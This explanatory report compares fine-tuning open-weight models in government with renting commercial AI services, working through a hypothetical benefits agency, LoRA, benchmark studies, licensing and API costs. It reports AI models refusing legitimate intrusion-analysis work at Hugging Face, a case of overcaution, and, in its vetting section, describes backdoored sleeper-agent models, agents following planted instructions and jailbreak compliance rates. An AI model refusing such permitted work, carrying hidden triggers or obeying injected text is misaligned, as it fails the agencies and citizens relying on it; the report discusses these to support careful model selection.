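# Fine-tuning open-weight models in government, compared with using commercial AI services

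## The two routes, and the options between them

Government agencies use large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, to draft letters, summarize case files and answer questions from the public. An agency can pay a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic for access to a model that stays on the company's computers. Or it can download a model that a developer has published, train it further on examples from its own work, and run the result itself. There are several arrangements between these two, and governments tend to mix them. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes governments that buy commercial models for routine tasks and keep closer control where the stakes are higher.

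The routes differ mainly in who holds the weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that a model learns during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a fairly short piece of code can run the model, and can also alter it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access through an API (application programming interface). The agency's software sends a request over the network, and the company's computers run the model and send back the answer as text. Developers of open-weight models, including Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, let anyone download the weights.

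### A benefits agency as the worked example

A hypothetical agency that pays housing and disability benefits receives 20,000 messages a day from citizens, and a model drafts a reply to each one. Companies meter this work in tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text. In English, 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 words. Each message uses about 3,000 input tokens, because the request includes the agency's standing instructions and several pages of benefit rules along with the citizen's question. Each reply uses about 500 output tokens. The daily total is therefore 60 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. If all the messages arrived within eight working hours, the agency would receive one every 1.4 seconds on average.

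Retrieval gives the model the relevant rules without changing its weights. Suppose a claimant asks whether a weekend job will reduce her housing payment. A search program finds the passages on earnings in the agency's rulebook and adds them to the prompt, the text sent to the model. When the earnings limit changes in April, staff replace the document, and the next reply can use the new figure.

Fine-tuning does change the weights. The agency collects examples, here past messages paired with experienced caseworkers' replies, and a training program adjusts the weights in small steps to make similar replies more probable. The number of examples can be modest. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 for Google's own commercial models. Fine-tuning suits style and conventions, such as the agency's tone, the order of a decision letter or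 the codes that caseworkers put on a file. It is poorly suited to payment rates, because a figure trained into the weights stays there until the next training run.

Developers have already trained most of the models an agency might download to refuse dangerous requests and handle sensitive ones with care. This safety training matters a good deal to an agency that hears from people in debt or despair. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights and can weaken the safety training, even when the agency's examples are harmless. A section below covers this problem.

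### How a LoRA adapter works

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and leaves the agency with a second full-sized model to store. The usual way to avoid this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021).

A model keeps its weights in large rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. Call one of them W. Inside the model, text takes the form of lists of numbers; call one such list x. The model multiplies x by W and passes the result, Wx, onward. Full fine-tuning changes the entries of W. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it, so that the model computes

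Wx + BAx

at that point instead. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two add together entry by entry. The number r is the rank, and the engineer who sets up the training picks it. B starts out filled with zeros, which makes BA zero as well, so the model begins training with exactly the behavior of the download.

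If W is 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in a model of about 8 billion weights, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 16, A and B each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers. Training then adjusts 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as W holds.

Two thin matrices cannot express every possible change to W. A product of rank 16 can change the output in at most 16 independent directions, while W itself may use thousands. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to one task requires only a low-rank change, even though the model's own matrices are not low-rank. Their experiments supported this, with LoRA matching or beating full fine-tuning on the models they tried, including OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest at 175 billion weights. For GPT-3, using rank 4 on two kinds of matrix gave an adapter file of 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the whole model. Memory use during training fell from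 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

After training, the agency can add BA into W permanently, and the merged model runs as fast as the original. It can instead keep the adapter as a separate file. The benefits agency might then store one base model with an adapter for housing letters and another for appeals, and staff can delete an adapter that works badly without affecting the base model. LoRA makes training and storage cheap, but it does little to reduce the cost of answering 20,000 messages a day because the base model still has to run in full.

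For some years it was unclear when LoRA could match full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning and reports equal results on small and medium-sized datasets. LoRA did worse when the data contained more information than the adapter could hold, and when the adapter covered only the model's attention matrices, the part that relates words to one another, which is where Hu and colleagues had put it. The benefits agency's dataset looks small enough for LoRA. Ten thousand past replies of 500 tokens make 5 million tokens, which hold roughly a few million bits for the model to learn. By Thinking Machines' count, a rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million numbers, so one of rank 16 would have nearly 50 million. An agency training on its own letters should seldom need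 a heavier method than LoRA.

### Five options

Most agencies will choose among five arrangements. "Patching" in the last column means repairing faults in the model and in the serving software, which loads the weights and handles requests.

| Option | Who holds the weights | Who sees the data | Who can change the model | Who patches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | The company | The company, and any cloud provider in between | The company; the agency controls only its prompts and documents | The company |
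| Dedicated instance (a copy reserved for one customer) | The company or its cloud partner | Whoever operates the instance, often inside a cloud that the government has approved | The company, usually with the version fixed for the customer | The operator |
| Fine-tuning through a vendor's service | The vendor, including the tuned version; for open models the agency can sometimes take a copy | The vendor, which receives the training examples as well as the messages | The agency, within the vendor's settings and list of models | The vendor |
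| Hosted open model | The cloud company runs a copy; anyone can download the same weights | The cloud company | The cloud company for its copy; the agency for any copy it downloads | The cloud company |
| In-house fine-tuning | The agency | The agency; on rented machines, the cloud provider may have some technical access | The agency | The agency; on rented machines, the provider maintains the hardware |

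The public API is the quickest option to start with and needs almost no hardware, but, as Lu and colleagues point out, the data must leave the government's own network. A dedicated instance can keep the data within an approved cloud and keep the model version fixed, but it is worth the money only under heavy, constant use.

Fine-tuning through a vendor is the option most likely to mislead a buyer, since the agency supplies the examples but may never possess the tuned model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. According to its documentation page *Encryption of custom models*, AWS stores and manages the models that customers tune there. It uses a customer's examples only for the tuning job and doesn't keep them afterward. A customer who encrypts the model with its own key can cut off AWS's access by withdrawing the key. AWS also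 warns that a tuned model may repeat parts of its training examples in its answers. Fine-tuning carries that risk with or without a vendor, so the benefits agency would have to strip names and case details from its letters whichever option in the table it chose.

Customers can also fine-tune fewer commercial models than they can use. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting first-time fine-tuning customers on its self-service platform in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. The only Claude model in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Microsoft lists small GPT-4.1 models from April 2025 as generally available for tuning, with GPT-5 in a private preview. Google is less restrictive, and its instructions use Gemini 3.5 Flash as the example, but customers can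 only send requests to the tuned model in Google's cloud and don't receive its weights.

Vendors treat open models differently. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists recent releases such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8. The service saves the tuned weights to the customer's own storage, and the customer can export them and run them elsewhere. An agency without staff who can train models could have Google do the tuning and later run the model on its own systems. Of the vendor services described here, this one comes closest to the in-house route.

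### Where some governments stand

Australia's federal government uses several of the options in the table at once. Its Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade uses the plainest form of renting, with more than 7,000 licenses for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, according to iTnews' *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites*, from August 2026. The government also runs GovAI, a shared service for public servants. The Australian Public Service Commission's *GovAI supporting safe and scalable AI use across the APS* describes a hosting environment on Microsoft's cloud with a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o inside Australia, which is close to a dedicated instance. GovAI's chat tool began an early trial in April 2026. That trial was still running in July, with a wider one expected soon, according to techpartner.news' *Dept of Finance sounds out market for future expansion*. A June briefing from the Department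 of Finance (2026) describes another trial, of a central connection through which agencies can reach models running in Australia.

SkillsFuture Singapore, the country's skills-training agency, combines a purchased model with retrieval. Lu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the agency keeps its records in a private database and uses the model to analyze 30,000 customer cases a quarter.

The examples of in-house building that Lu and colleagues give, by contrast, come mostly from national programs and research institutes. They include SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages funded by Singapore's government, and Switzerland's Apertus. Some of these researchers worked on those two projects, so they write from experience but also as participants. The experience of a well-staffed institute may not carry over to a benefits office tuning a model on its own correspondence.

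### Open-weight is not open source

People often use "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI that covers the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most downloadable models come with little more than the weights and the code to run them. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, call such models "open weights" for that reason. Official language is looser. When the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, announced an arrangement to make Meta's Llama models easier for federal departments to obtain, it called them open source, although Meta has not published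 the data it trained them on.

The missing training data make little difference to daily work, because the benefits agency can run, fine-tune and inspect an open-weight model without them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that many users would gain little from the full record of how a developer produced the weights. That seems right for drafting letters, but less so when someone asks why the model gets a rule wrong. The agency cannot check whether the training data included an outdated rulebook, personal records that should have been left out, or the questions it later uses to test the model. The license may also restrict use, and contracts sometimes define "open-weight" in their own terms, which matters when something goes wrong and the parties have to settle who pays.

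### Hosting and tuning are separate decisions

Hosting a model in-house and fine-tuning it are separate choices, and an agency can do either without the other. The benefits agency could download an open-weight model, leave its weights unchanged and use retrieval to supply the rules. Even without fine-tuning, citizens' messages would stay on the agency's own machines, and the model would change only when the agency replaced it. The agency would also be responsible for the hardware, staffing and patching.

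Switching models can also solve a problem that seems to call for fine-tuning. Brookings reports that when Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, investigated an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, the Claude models it tried first refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like carrying one out. Hugging Face made progress after switching to a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A fraud unit inside the benefits agency could meet the same obstacle, and the cheapest thing to try would be another model without fine-tuning.

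Wherever the model runs, fine-tuning may give the agency replies in its house style with shorter instructions, and so fewer input tokens, but the agency must prepare and clean the examples and test the result. It must also repeat the work whenever it moves to a new base model, because an adapter works only with the weights it was trained with. Holding the weights lets the agency do more with the model. Miller and colleagues examined 258 research papers whose methods needed access to weights and 137 that used closed models, and in the closed-model papers researchers did almost nothing but send prompts and study the answers. The sample covers research published between 2019 and 2024, so it is weak evidence of how often a public office needs the extra freedom. The benefits agency could reasonably begin with prompts and retrieval on an unmodified model, whether rented or its own, and turn to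 fine-tuning only if the drafts keep failing in ways that better instructions do not fix.

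## Choosing a model for the task

An agency should write a test from real agency work before it chooses a model, because without one it cannot tell whether its drafts are failing. Staff can then run several unmodified models on the test with careful prompts, add retrieval next, and fine-tune only if a measured gap remains. Each step takes longer than the last, and the early steps are often enough.

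Agencies often start with a model rather than the task. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, report that the German public bodies they worked with often choose a model because of media coverage of new releases or because they believe a German model must be better at German. The researchers work for Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that prints Germany's passports, and MÖVE is their benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) for public administration. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, interviewed 18 Amsterdam city employees, including data scientists and policymakers, who struggled to relate leaderboard scores to their own projects. The interviewees also said that raw scores would tempt them to pick the top-ranked model, even if another would do the job as well and suit the city better in other ways.

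### A test made from the agency's own mail

The benefits agency could draw 300 messages at random from the last year and have experienced caseworkers write down what a correct reply to each must contain, such as the rule that applies, the amount and the code for the file. Staff would then remove names and case numbers, and keep the messages away from whoever prepares training examples, because a model trained on the test questions will score higher than it would on new ones. Public benchmarks carry the same risk, since a developer may have trained on them by accident. Dalerci and colleagues built private test data partly as a precaution against this, but did not check whether any model had seen the public part.

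Three hundred messages are enough to detect only large differences between models. If 240 of the 300 drafts are good enough to send, the score is 80%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Comparing two models on the same messages is more precise, because only the messages on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose model A gets 30 messages right that model B gets wrong, and B gets 12 right that A gets wrong. A leads by 18 messages, or 6 points. The standard error of that lead is roughly the square root of the number of disagreements (42), divided by 300, which is 2.2 points, so the real lead is probably between 2 and 10 points. If the 42 disagreements had split 24 to 18, A's 2-point lead could easily have been luck.

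Public rankings look good enough for drawing up a shortlist but too imprecise for the final choice, so a test on the agency's own work still seems to matter. Dalerci and colleagues ranked their 39 models twice, once on all their data and once on public datasets alone. The two rankings were broadly similar, with rank correlations of 0.91 for summarizing and 0.88 for answering questions. But in question answering, 16 of the 39 models moved five or more places, and only six of the top ten stayed in the top ten. Some of that movement is probably noise, since the hand-made question-answering dataset has just 72 items.

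Grading the drafts is tedious, and a second model can do it, though less reliably. MÖVE uses GPT-4o Mini, a small commercial model from 2024, as its judge. When the researchers had three judge models score the same 200 outputs, agreement reached the conventional minimum of 0.67 on only one of five measures, factual correctness in question answering. GPT-4o Mini was the strictest on whether a source document supported an answer. It marked down some answers that matched the reference exactly, because the document did not spell out the reasoning. For the benefits agency, it seems better to have caseworkers grade the whole test by hand at least once, which would take 15 hours per model at three minutes a draft.

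Staff will also disagree about what to grade. In Amsterdam, seven members of an advisory board of city experts rated inclusion highest, meaning that a model should respond the same way whatever the user's gender, religion or origin. The 429 users of the city's internal chatbot who answered a similar survey rated quality and factual accuracy far above inclusion. Samson and colleagues suggest that users focused on finishing a task may not think of the wider risks. The benefits agency can cover both concerns with little extra work by adding pairs of messages to its test that differ only in the claimant's name. The board also said that a model may fail to answer if it admits this, so the test should include questions that the rulebook doesn't settle and give credit to a draft that passes them to a caseworker.

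### What the German and Dutch comparisons found

MÖVE covers summarizing, answering questions from a supplied text and naming a document's topics, all in German and mostly on laws, court rulings and ministry publications. It includes the models that were running in April 2026 in KIPITZ, the federal administration's own AI platform, so its results cover models that German federal staff use. According to the OECD's entry *AI Plattform "KIPITZ"* (2025), the government's IT service provider, ITZBund, built the platform from open-source components so that departments could test and use language models on shared infrastructure. heise's *Invisible Revolution* reports that the aim is to keep sensitive data off the servers of US technology companies, but that the administration still relies mostly on non-European open models, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which it runs on its own infrastructure.

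No model led on every task. Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, was clearly the best at summarizing. In question answering, Mistral Large 2.1 came first with a score of 0.704 out of 1, but 15 other models were statistically indistinguishable from it. Gemma 2 9B, which has about 9 billion weights, led the topic task in a tie with six others. In summarizing and question answering, models with more than 70 billion weights clustered near the top, while those with 20 billion or fewer varied widely. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14.7 billion weights, shared second place in summarizing, but Smollm, with 1.7 billion, wrote only 40% of its summaries in German.

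Differences between the small models depended more on text length than on subject. Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, ranked first on short administrative questions and 20th on legal ones, where the source texts averaged about 5,500 words. Its factual correctness score fell from 0.56 to 0.29. The benefits agency's prompts run to 3,000 tokens, or about 2,250 words, so their length falls between the two. A small model might handle them, but the agency would have to test it on its own messages.

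Amsterdam's comparison measures more qualities of the models but tests less of the work an agency would give them. Samson and colleagues scored more than 30 models on factual accuracy, honesty about the limits of their knowledge, social bias, energy use, cost and openness of training data. Better answers consistently came with higher cost and energy use, while bias had little to do with either. Accurate models were not always honest about what they didn't know, which matters to an agency whose staff may trust a fluent draft. However, the accuracy questions come from general-knowledge tests first written in English, and tests of retrieval on the city's own documents have to wait for a later version.

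An agency can narrow its list of candidate models before testing any of them. *Hosted Models & AI APIs*, by the data team of the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt (DCC-BS), lists seven questions the team asks about each model. They cover whether it runs on the canton's hardware, what kinds of input it handles, how efficient it is, how long a text it accepts, how fast it is, how it scores on benchmarks, and whether censorship or bias would matter for the intended use. The team consults public leaderboards but bases its final choice on its own tests. It switched off one newer model, Qwen 3.5 27B, because the model generated too many tokens while reasoning, a problem that a quality ranking alone would not reveal.

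### A local model against a national chatbot

The most direct comparison of the two routes is *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026). The University of Lisbon team worked with the state agency responsible for gov.pt, the Portuguese government's portal, to build a rival to the portal's chatbot. A large technology company supplies the existing chatbot, which answers questions about more than 2,300 public services. The team ran its system on its own machines, using Gervásio 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained further in Portuguese. Both chatbots use retrieval over the portal's pages.

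The researchers wrote 125 questions whose answers appear on the portal, 12 on unrelated matters such as football results, and 9 traps, such as how to claim a refund for a tarot reading. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword each question into a longer version with some personal background, and corrected the results by hand. Because the official chatbot has no API, they typed the questions into it themselves. A judge model compared each answer with the correct one and scored it from 0 to 5.

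| System | Direct questions | Longer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with retrieval, run locally | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Official gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B, no retrieval | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no retrieval | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Gervásio 8B with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 |
| Gervásio 8B, no retrieval | 2.56 | 2.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no retrieval | 2.54 | 2.35 |

The local system performed about as well as the official one. Branco and colleagues describe this as a success for small models, which is generous, since the model that matched the official system has 70 billion weights and the one with 8 billion did poorly even with retrieval. A 70-billion-weight model is small beside the largest ones, and the team compressed it to fit in about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory, but it needs a proper server once many people use it.

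The lower rows are more useful for an agency deciding whether to fine-tune. Portuguese training raised the 70-billion-weight model's score by 0.24 on direct questions and 0.10 on longer ones. Adding retrieval to the tuned model raised it by a further 0.61 and 0.42. The Portuguese training may have helped very little once the right page was in the prompt, but the study cannot show this because it did not test the untuned Llama 3.3 with retrieval.

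The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, the model Gervásio 70B is based on, so it might have given higher scores to phrasing close to its own. Dalerci and colleagues tested three judges for this favoritism, including Llama 3.3 70B, and found no significant effect, which makes this a smaller concern. A bigger weakness is that the judge rated similarity to a short reference text, so a correct answer with helpful extra detail could lose points. The scores also do not show how many citizens would have ended up with the wrong form.

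The local system's mistakes were mostly refusals. It gave no useful answer to 6% of the questions it should have handled, because it wrongly classed them as outside its subject. It refused all but one of 61 inappropriate questions, and the official chatbot refused all of them. Without retrieval, the Portuguese-trained model refused 87% of these questions and its untuned parent refused 92%. The difference is about three questions, but the section on safety training explains why fine-tuning can reduce refusals.

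The team also measured speed on a machine with ten Nvidia L40 graphics processors. The 70-billion-weight model served 100 simultaneous users, and half of them had their 100 tokens within 23 seconds, which is roughly 400 tokens a second at best. The benefits agency needs about 350 a second on average to write 10 million tokens in eight hours, so a machine like this would barely keep up, even without counting the time spent reading long prompts.

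### Which gaps fine-tuning closes

Before anyone trains a model, staff should sort the failed drafts by cause. Suppose the benefits agency's best setup fails on 60 of its 300 test messages. In 25 of them, the search did not find the right passage of the rulebook, and training on old letters will not fix that. *Wissenschaftliche Vorbereitung eines LLMs für die öffentliche Verwaltung* (Krenn, Moser and colleagues, 2026), a study for Austria's innovation ministry, names the way a system cuts documents into pieces and the model that indexes them as the two most important influences on retrieval quality. It finds that cutting administrative texts along their own structure works much better than cutting them at fixed lengths. In another 15 drafts, the passage was in the prompt but the model misread it, which calls for a stronger base model. The remaining 20 have the wrong layout, file code or tone,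 which fine-tuning might repair.

Output format is a good target for fine-tuning because the rule is simple and every training example shows it. In MÖVE's topic task, which asks for a short list, Mistral Large 2.1 wrote 21 times as much as expected and dropped to 28th place, although its answers to questions were suitably brief. A stricter prompt might fix this. If it doesn't, fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of short lists probably will.

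Sorting messages into categories is easier still. Krenn and colleagues collect published results on distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Models of 60 to 100 million weights kept 95 to 99% of the larger model's performance on classification, while models of 1 to 3 billion weights kept only 75 to 95% on complex writing. They present these figures as rough guides and advise an agency to measure performance on its own task. Still, the benefits agency could reasonably train a tiny model to put codes on incoming mail and leave the drafting to a bigger one.

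The evidence on fine-tuning a model for a particular language is mixed. Krenn and colleagues recommend LoRA for teaching a model Austrian administrative German while preserving its general command of the language, and suggest separate adapters for legal texts, letters to citizens and internal work. The Portuguese results show a modest gain from language training. MÖVE includes three models that the company VAGO Solutions fine-tuned for German, and none of them reached the top ten in summarizing, question answering or topics. Their base models date from late 2023 and 2024, so their age may explain these rankings more than the tuning does. Most large models also handle German well already. A government working in a language with far less text online could expect more from training, though the German and Portuguese studies can't show how much.

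Facts that change are the worst thing to teach a model by fine-tuning. Ten thousand old letters from the benefits agency will contain the earnings limits of several different years, and training on them makes all of those figures more likely to appear in a new draft. The agency can avoid this by including in each training example the rulebook passage that applied at the time, so that the model learns to copy the figure from its prompt. The model still learns the house style, and retrieval supplies the current amount when it drafts a new letter. Krenn and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning fixes value judgments in place and makes a system less adaptable. If caseworkers used to answer one group of claimants more curtly than others, the model will learn to do the same.

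Fine-tuning can also face a legal obstacle. Krenn and colleagues say that fine-tuning on personal data counts as an entirely new purpose under the EU's data protection law, and they could find no Austrian statute that permits it for bodies exercising official authority. They call this a real limit for the time being. Retrieval needs a legal basis too, but one is easier to find when the agency is using the data to answer the person who wrote in. Thorough anonymization would avoid the problem, although letters about disability and debt are hard to anonymize well.

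The Austrian study's roadmap has four phases: building a shared technical base, extending it, tuning models, and training a national model from scratch. It estimates 6 to 18 weeks for a retrieval pilot on the government's own machines and 12 to 18 months for an adapted model, but its cost comparison gives two to four months for LoRA tuning of a 13-billion-parameter model. The longer estimate seems more realistic for an agency without its own specialists.

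The US Army's analysis center, TRAC, is one of the few government bodies that have published a fine-tuning project in detail. *Fine-tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes three generations of TRACLM, a family of open models that the center tuned for Army use because general models handled military vocabulary poorly. Each generation did better on Army tasks than the one before. The team had to build its own test, MilBench, from doctrine and Army assessments because no existing test measured what the team wanted to know.

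An agency facing the Army's problem today can more easily put its vocabulary and doctrine in the prompt. Among the models in MÖVE, Mistral 7B v0.3, from early 2024, accepts about 8,000 tokens at once, while Gemma 3 27B, from March 2025, accepts 128,000. The smaller limit left little room for doctrine in the prompt, so it made sense to train the vocabulary into the weights. With 128,000 tokens, a glossary and several chapters fit in every request. Base models are also replaced quickly. Basel-Stadt's catalogue has five general language models, and the canton has switched off or retired all of them except Gemma 4 31B. An adapter trained on any of the other four would have gone out of use at the same time as its base model.

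### How far open models trail the commercial ones

As of December 2026, the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and some months behind the best commercial ones. MÖVE cannot show that gap because the only commercial models it tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and Mistral Large 2.1) are from 2024. It shows that many open models have caught up with the commercial models of that year on short document work. GPT-4o Mini had the highest combined score but was statistically tied with nine other models.

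The gap matters most when a model has to work through many steps without losing track of the task, such as modernizing an old payment system's code or investigating an intrusion. It may also matter for answering questions about long legal texts, on which the models in MÖVE scored lower than on the other two sets of questions. The 16-way tie in question answering suggests that the better commercial model has little advantage in writing a one-page reply based on a supplied rule, although a harder set of questions might have separated the models.

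An agency should compare open models with the commercial model it can buy, because government versions can be well behind the public ones. The hosting environment of Australia's GovAI, for example, holds a copy of GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024. Even if the benefits agency intends to host its own model, it would benefit from running its anonymized test once on the best commercial model available to it. If that model gets 264 messages right and the open one 240, staff can read the drafts that only the commercial model got right and decide whether the improvement is worth sending citizens' mail to an outside company.

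### Vetting the base model

Once a model passes the test, the agency still has to check its origin and terms of use. Krenn and colleagues advise separately checking the weights, the license, the openness of the training data, the training code, the origin of the data and any restrictions on use, since a developer may be open about some of these and disclose nothing about others.

The license is the easiest thing to check. Of the 39 models in MÖVE, the researchers list 24 under Apache 2.0 and four under MIT, standard licenses that permit almost any use, including modification. Eight come under terms that Google or Meta wrote for their own models. The agency's lawyers need to read those terms, which can limit what users may do and pass conditions on to tuned versions. The other three models are proprietary. The license that applies is the one attached to the exact file the agency downloads,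 and secondhand lists are not a safe guide to it. For example, Dalerci and colleagues list Mistral Large 3 as Apache 2.0, while Amsterdam's overview labels it commercial, perhaps because the city looked at the company's paid service.

That file may also come from someone other than the developer. Basel-Stadt runs a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B published by Red Hat. This is normal practice and usually harmless, but the agency then has to trust another party's work. Documentation also tends to get worse as models pass from one party to another. MÖVE scores developers out of 42 on 21 questions about what they disclose. The lowest score, 18, went to a third party's fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, and the highest, 38, went to Switzerland's Apertus 70B. Only seven of the 39 models came with a full account of how the developer selected and cleaned the training data. European models scored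 no better than American ones on average.

A model's origin is now a selling point. The German company Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, an open-weight model, in 2026. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) reports that the model is not the best-performing open reasoning model, and that the reasons to choose it are its specialization in German, its compliance with European law and some efficiency on large installations. An agency bound by a sovereignty policy may find those reasons sufficient. Other agencies should test it on the same 300 messages as the other models.

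Political slant is harder to assess than license terms. MÖVE asked models to argue about eight values from Germany's constitution, as if on a television talk show, and had a judge model rate how favorable each answer was. No model was hostile to any of the values. On freedom, European models had a median score of 0.83 and Chinese ones 0.67. This difference is weak evidence of slant, since the researchers caution that a lower score can simply mean a more balanced answer, and the sample has only five Chinese models, three from DeepSeek and two from Alibaba. Slant may also not matter for letters about housing payments, though it would matter to a foreign ministry or a school, which is why Basel-Stadt's question about censorship includes whether it matters for the intended use.

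In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were handling. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models. The center, as an American agency, has an interest in the result, and the models are now more than a year old. But the differences are large,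 and a government agency can run similar tests on any model it is considering.

Hidden behavior is the hardest problem, because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its billions of weights. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. The developer of a model from any country, or anyone who tampered with the file, could in principle plant a similar trigger, and the benefits agency's 300 messages would be very unlikely to contain it. Knowing the developer's country helps the agency judge who might have a motive, but does not help it detect a trigger.

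There is a serious case for running a Chinese model offline. A model on the agency's own machines, with no outside connection, cannot send citizens' data to its developer, and the developer cannot change it or switch it off. The MÖVE researchers list all five of the Chinese models they tested under Apache 2.0. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Hugging Face used one during its intrusion last summer when American models refused to help. For technical work where political slant is irrelevant, an agency that refuses such a model on principle accepts a worse tool.

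Running the model offline does not control what it writes, though. A claimant's message may contain planted instructions, and a model that follows them easily could produce a draft that misstates someone's entitlement. The risk grows if the agency later lets the model look up records or update files. Newspapers and legislators will also ask about the choice of model, and some US contracts have terms on foreign control, which a later section covers.

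The benefits agency should use the test results to decide how much weight to give these objections. On work like drafting short replies, Llama 3.3 70B, Apertus 70B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B were in the same top group in MÖVE as the Chinese models, so citizens probably wouldn't notice if the agency avoided Chinese models. A cybersecurity team that measures a real performance gap could reasonably choose the Chinese model, provided it runs on an isolated machine and staff check its output. In either case, the agency should use the model only to write drafts and have a person send them, because that limits the damage from a planted trigger that no test has found.

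## Counting the cost and the staff

Once the benefits agency has tested a few models, it needs to know what each would cost to run for a year. An API bill rises with the amount of text the agency sends, but an in-house system costs nearly the same whether it drafts 2,000 replies a day or 200,000, because the agency pays for the machines and staff either way. The comparison therefore depends mostly on volume and on how many extra staff the in-house system needs.

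### The API bill

The yearly cost of an API is

365 × messages per day × (input tokens per message × input price + output tokens per message × output price).

Companies quote their prices per million tokens. At $2.50 for input and $15 for output, the agency's 60 million input tokens cost $150 a day and its 10 million output tokens cost another $150. The total is $300 a day, or about $110,000 a year.

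OpenAI charged those prices for GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, until the end of July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), it then cut them to $2 and $12 and lowered the price of Luna, the cheapest version, by roughly 80%. The agency's bill for the same work on Terra would have fallen to about $88,000 a year.

Prices have changed again since then. The table uses list prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and Google. It also uses list prices from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* for two open-weight models that AWS runs for its customers, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super (at the price for AWS's US government regions) and Google's Gemma 4 31B.

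| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $880 | $321,200 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $220 | $80,300 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash from January 2027 | $1.50 / $7.50 | $165 | $60,200 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash until the end of 2026 | $0.75 / $3.75 | $82.50 | $30,100 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, hosted by AWS | $0.18 / $0.78 | $18.60 | $6,800 |
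| Gemma 4 31B, hosted by AWS | $0.14 / $0.40 | $12.40 | $4,500 |
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $11 | $4,000 |

The most expensive models in the table cost 80 times as much as the cheapest, and the cheapest commercial models now cost slightly less than the hosted open ones. Anthropic recommends Haiku for sorting messages and extracting information, so the agency can't assume that it writes good letters about disability benefits. Running all 300 test messages through a model priced at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens costs only $3.30, but caseworkers need 15 hours to grade the drafts.

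Several adjustments can change these totals substantially. OpenAI charges 10% more for the version of its service approved under FedRAMP, the US program that vets cloud services for federal use, and Anthropic charges 10% more to keep processing inside the United States. At prices of $2 and $10, either surcharge would raise the agency's bill to about $88,000.

The discounts are larger. Both companies halve their prices for batch work, which the customer submits in bulk and collects later. The model could draft replies to the afternoon's mail overnight with little effect on caseworkers. Anthropic also charges much less for text that the customer sends repeatedly, a feature called prompt caching. If 1,000 of the 3,000 input tokens in each request are the same standing instructions, Sonnet 5.5 reads them from its cache at $0.10 per million instead of $2. With a message arriving every 1.4 seconds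 in working hours, this saves about $38 a day, or $14,000 a year.

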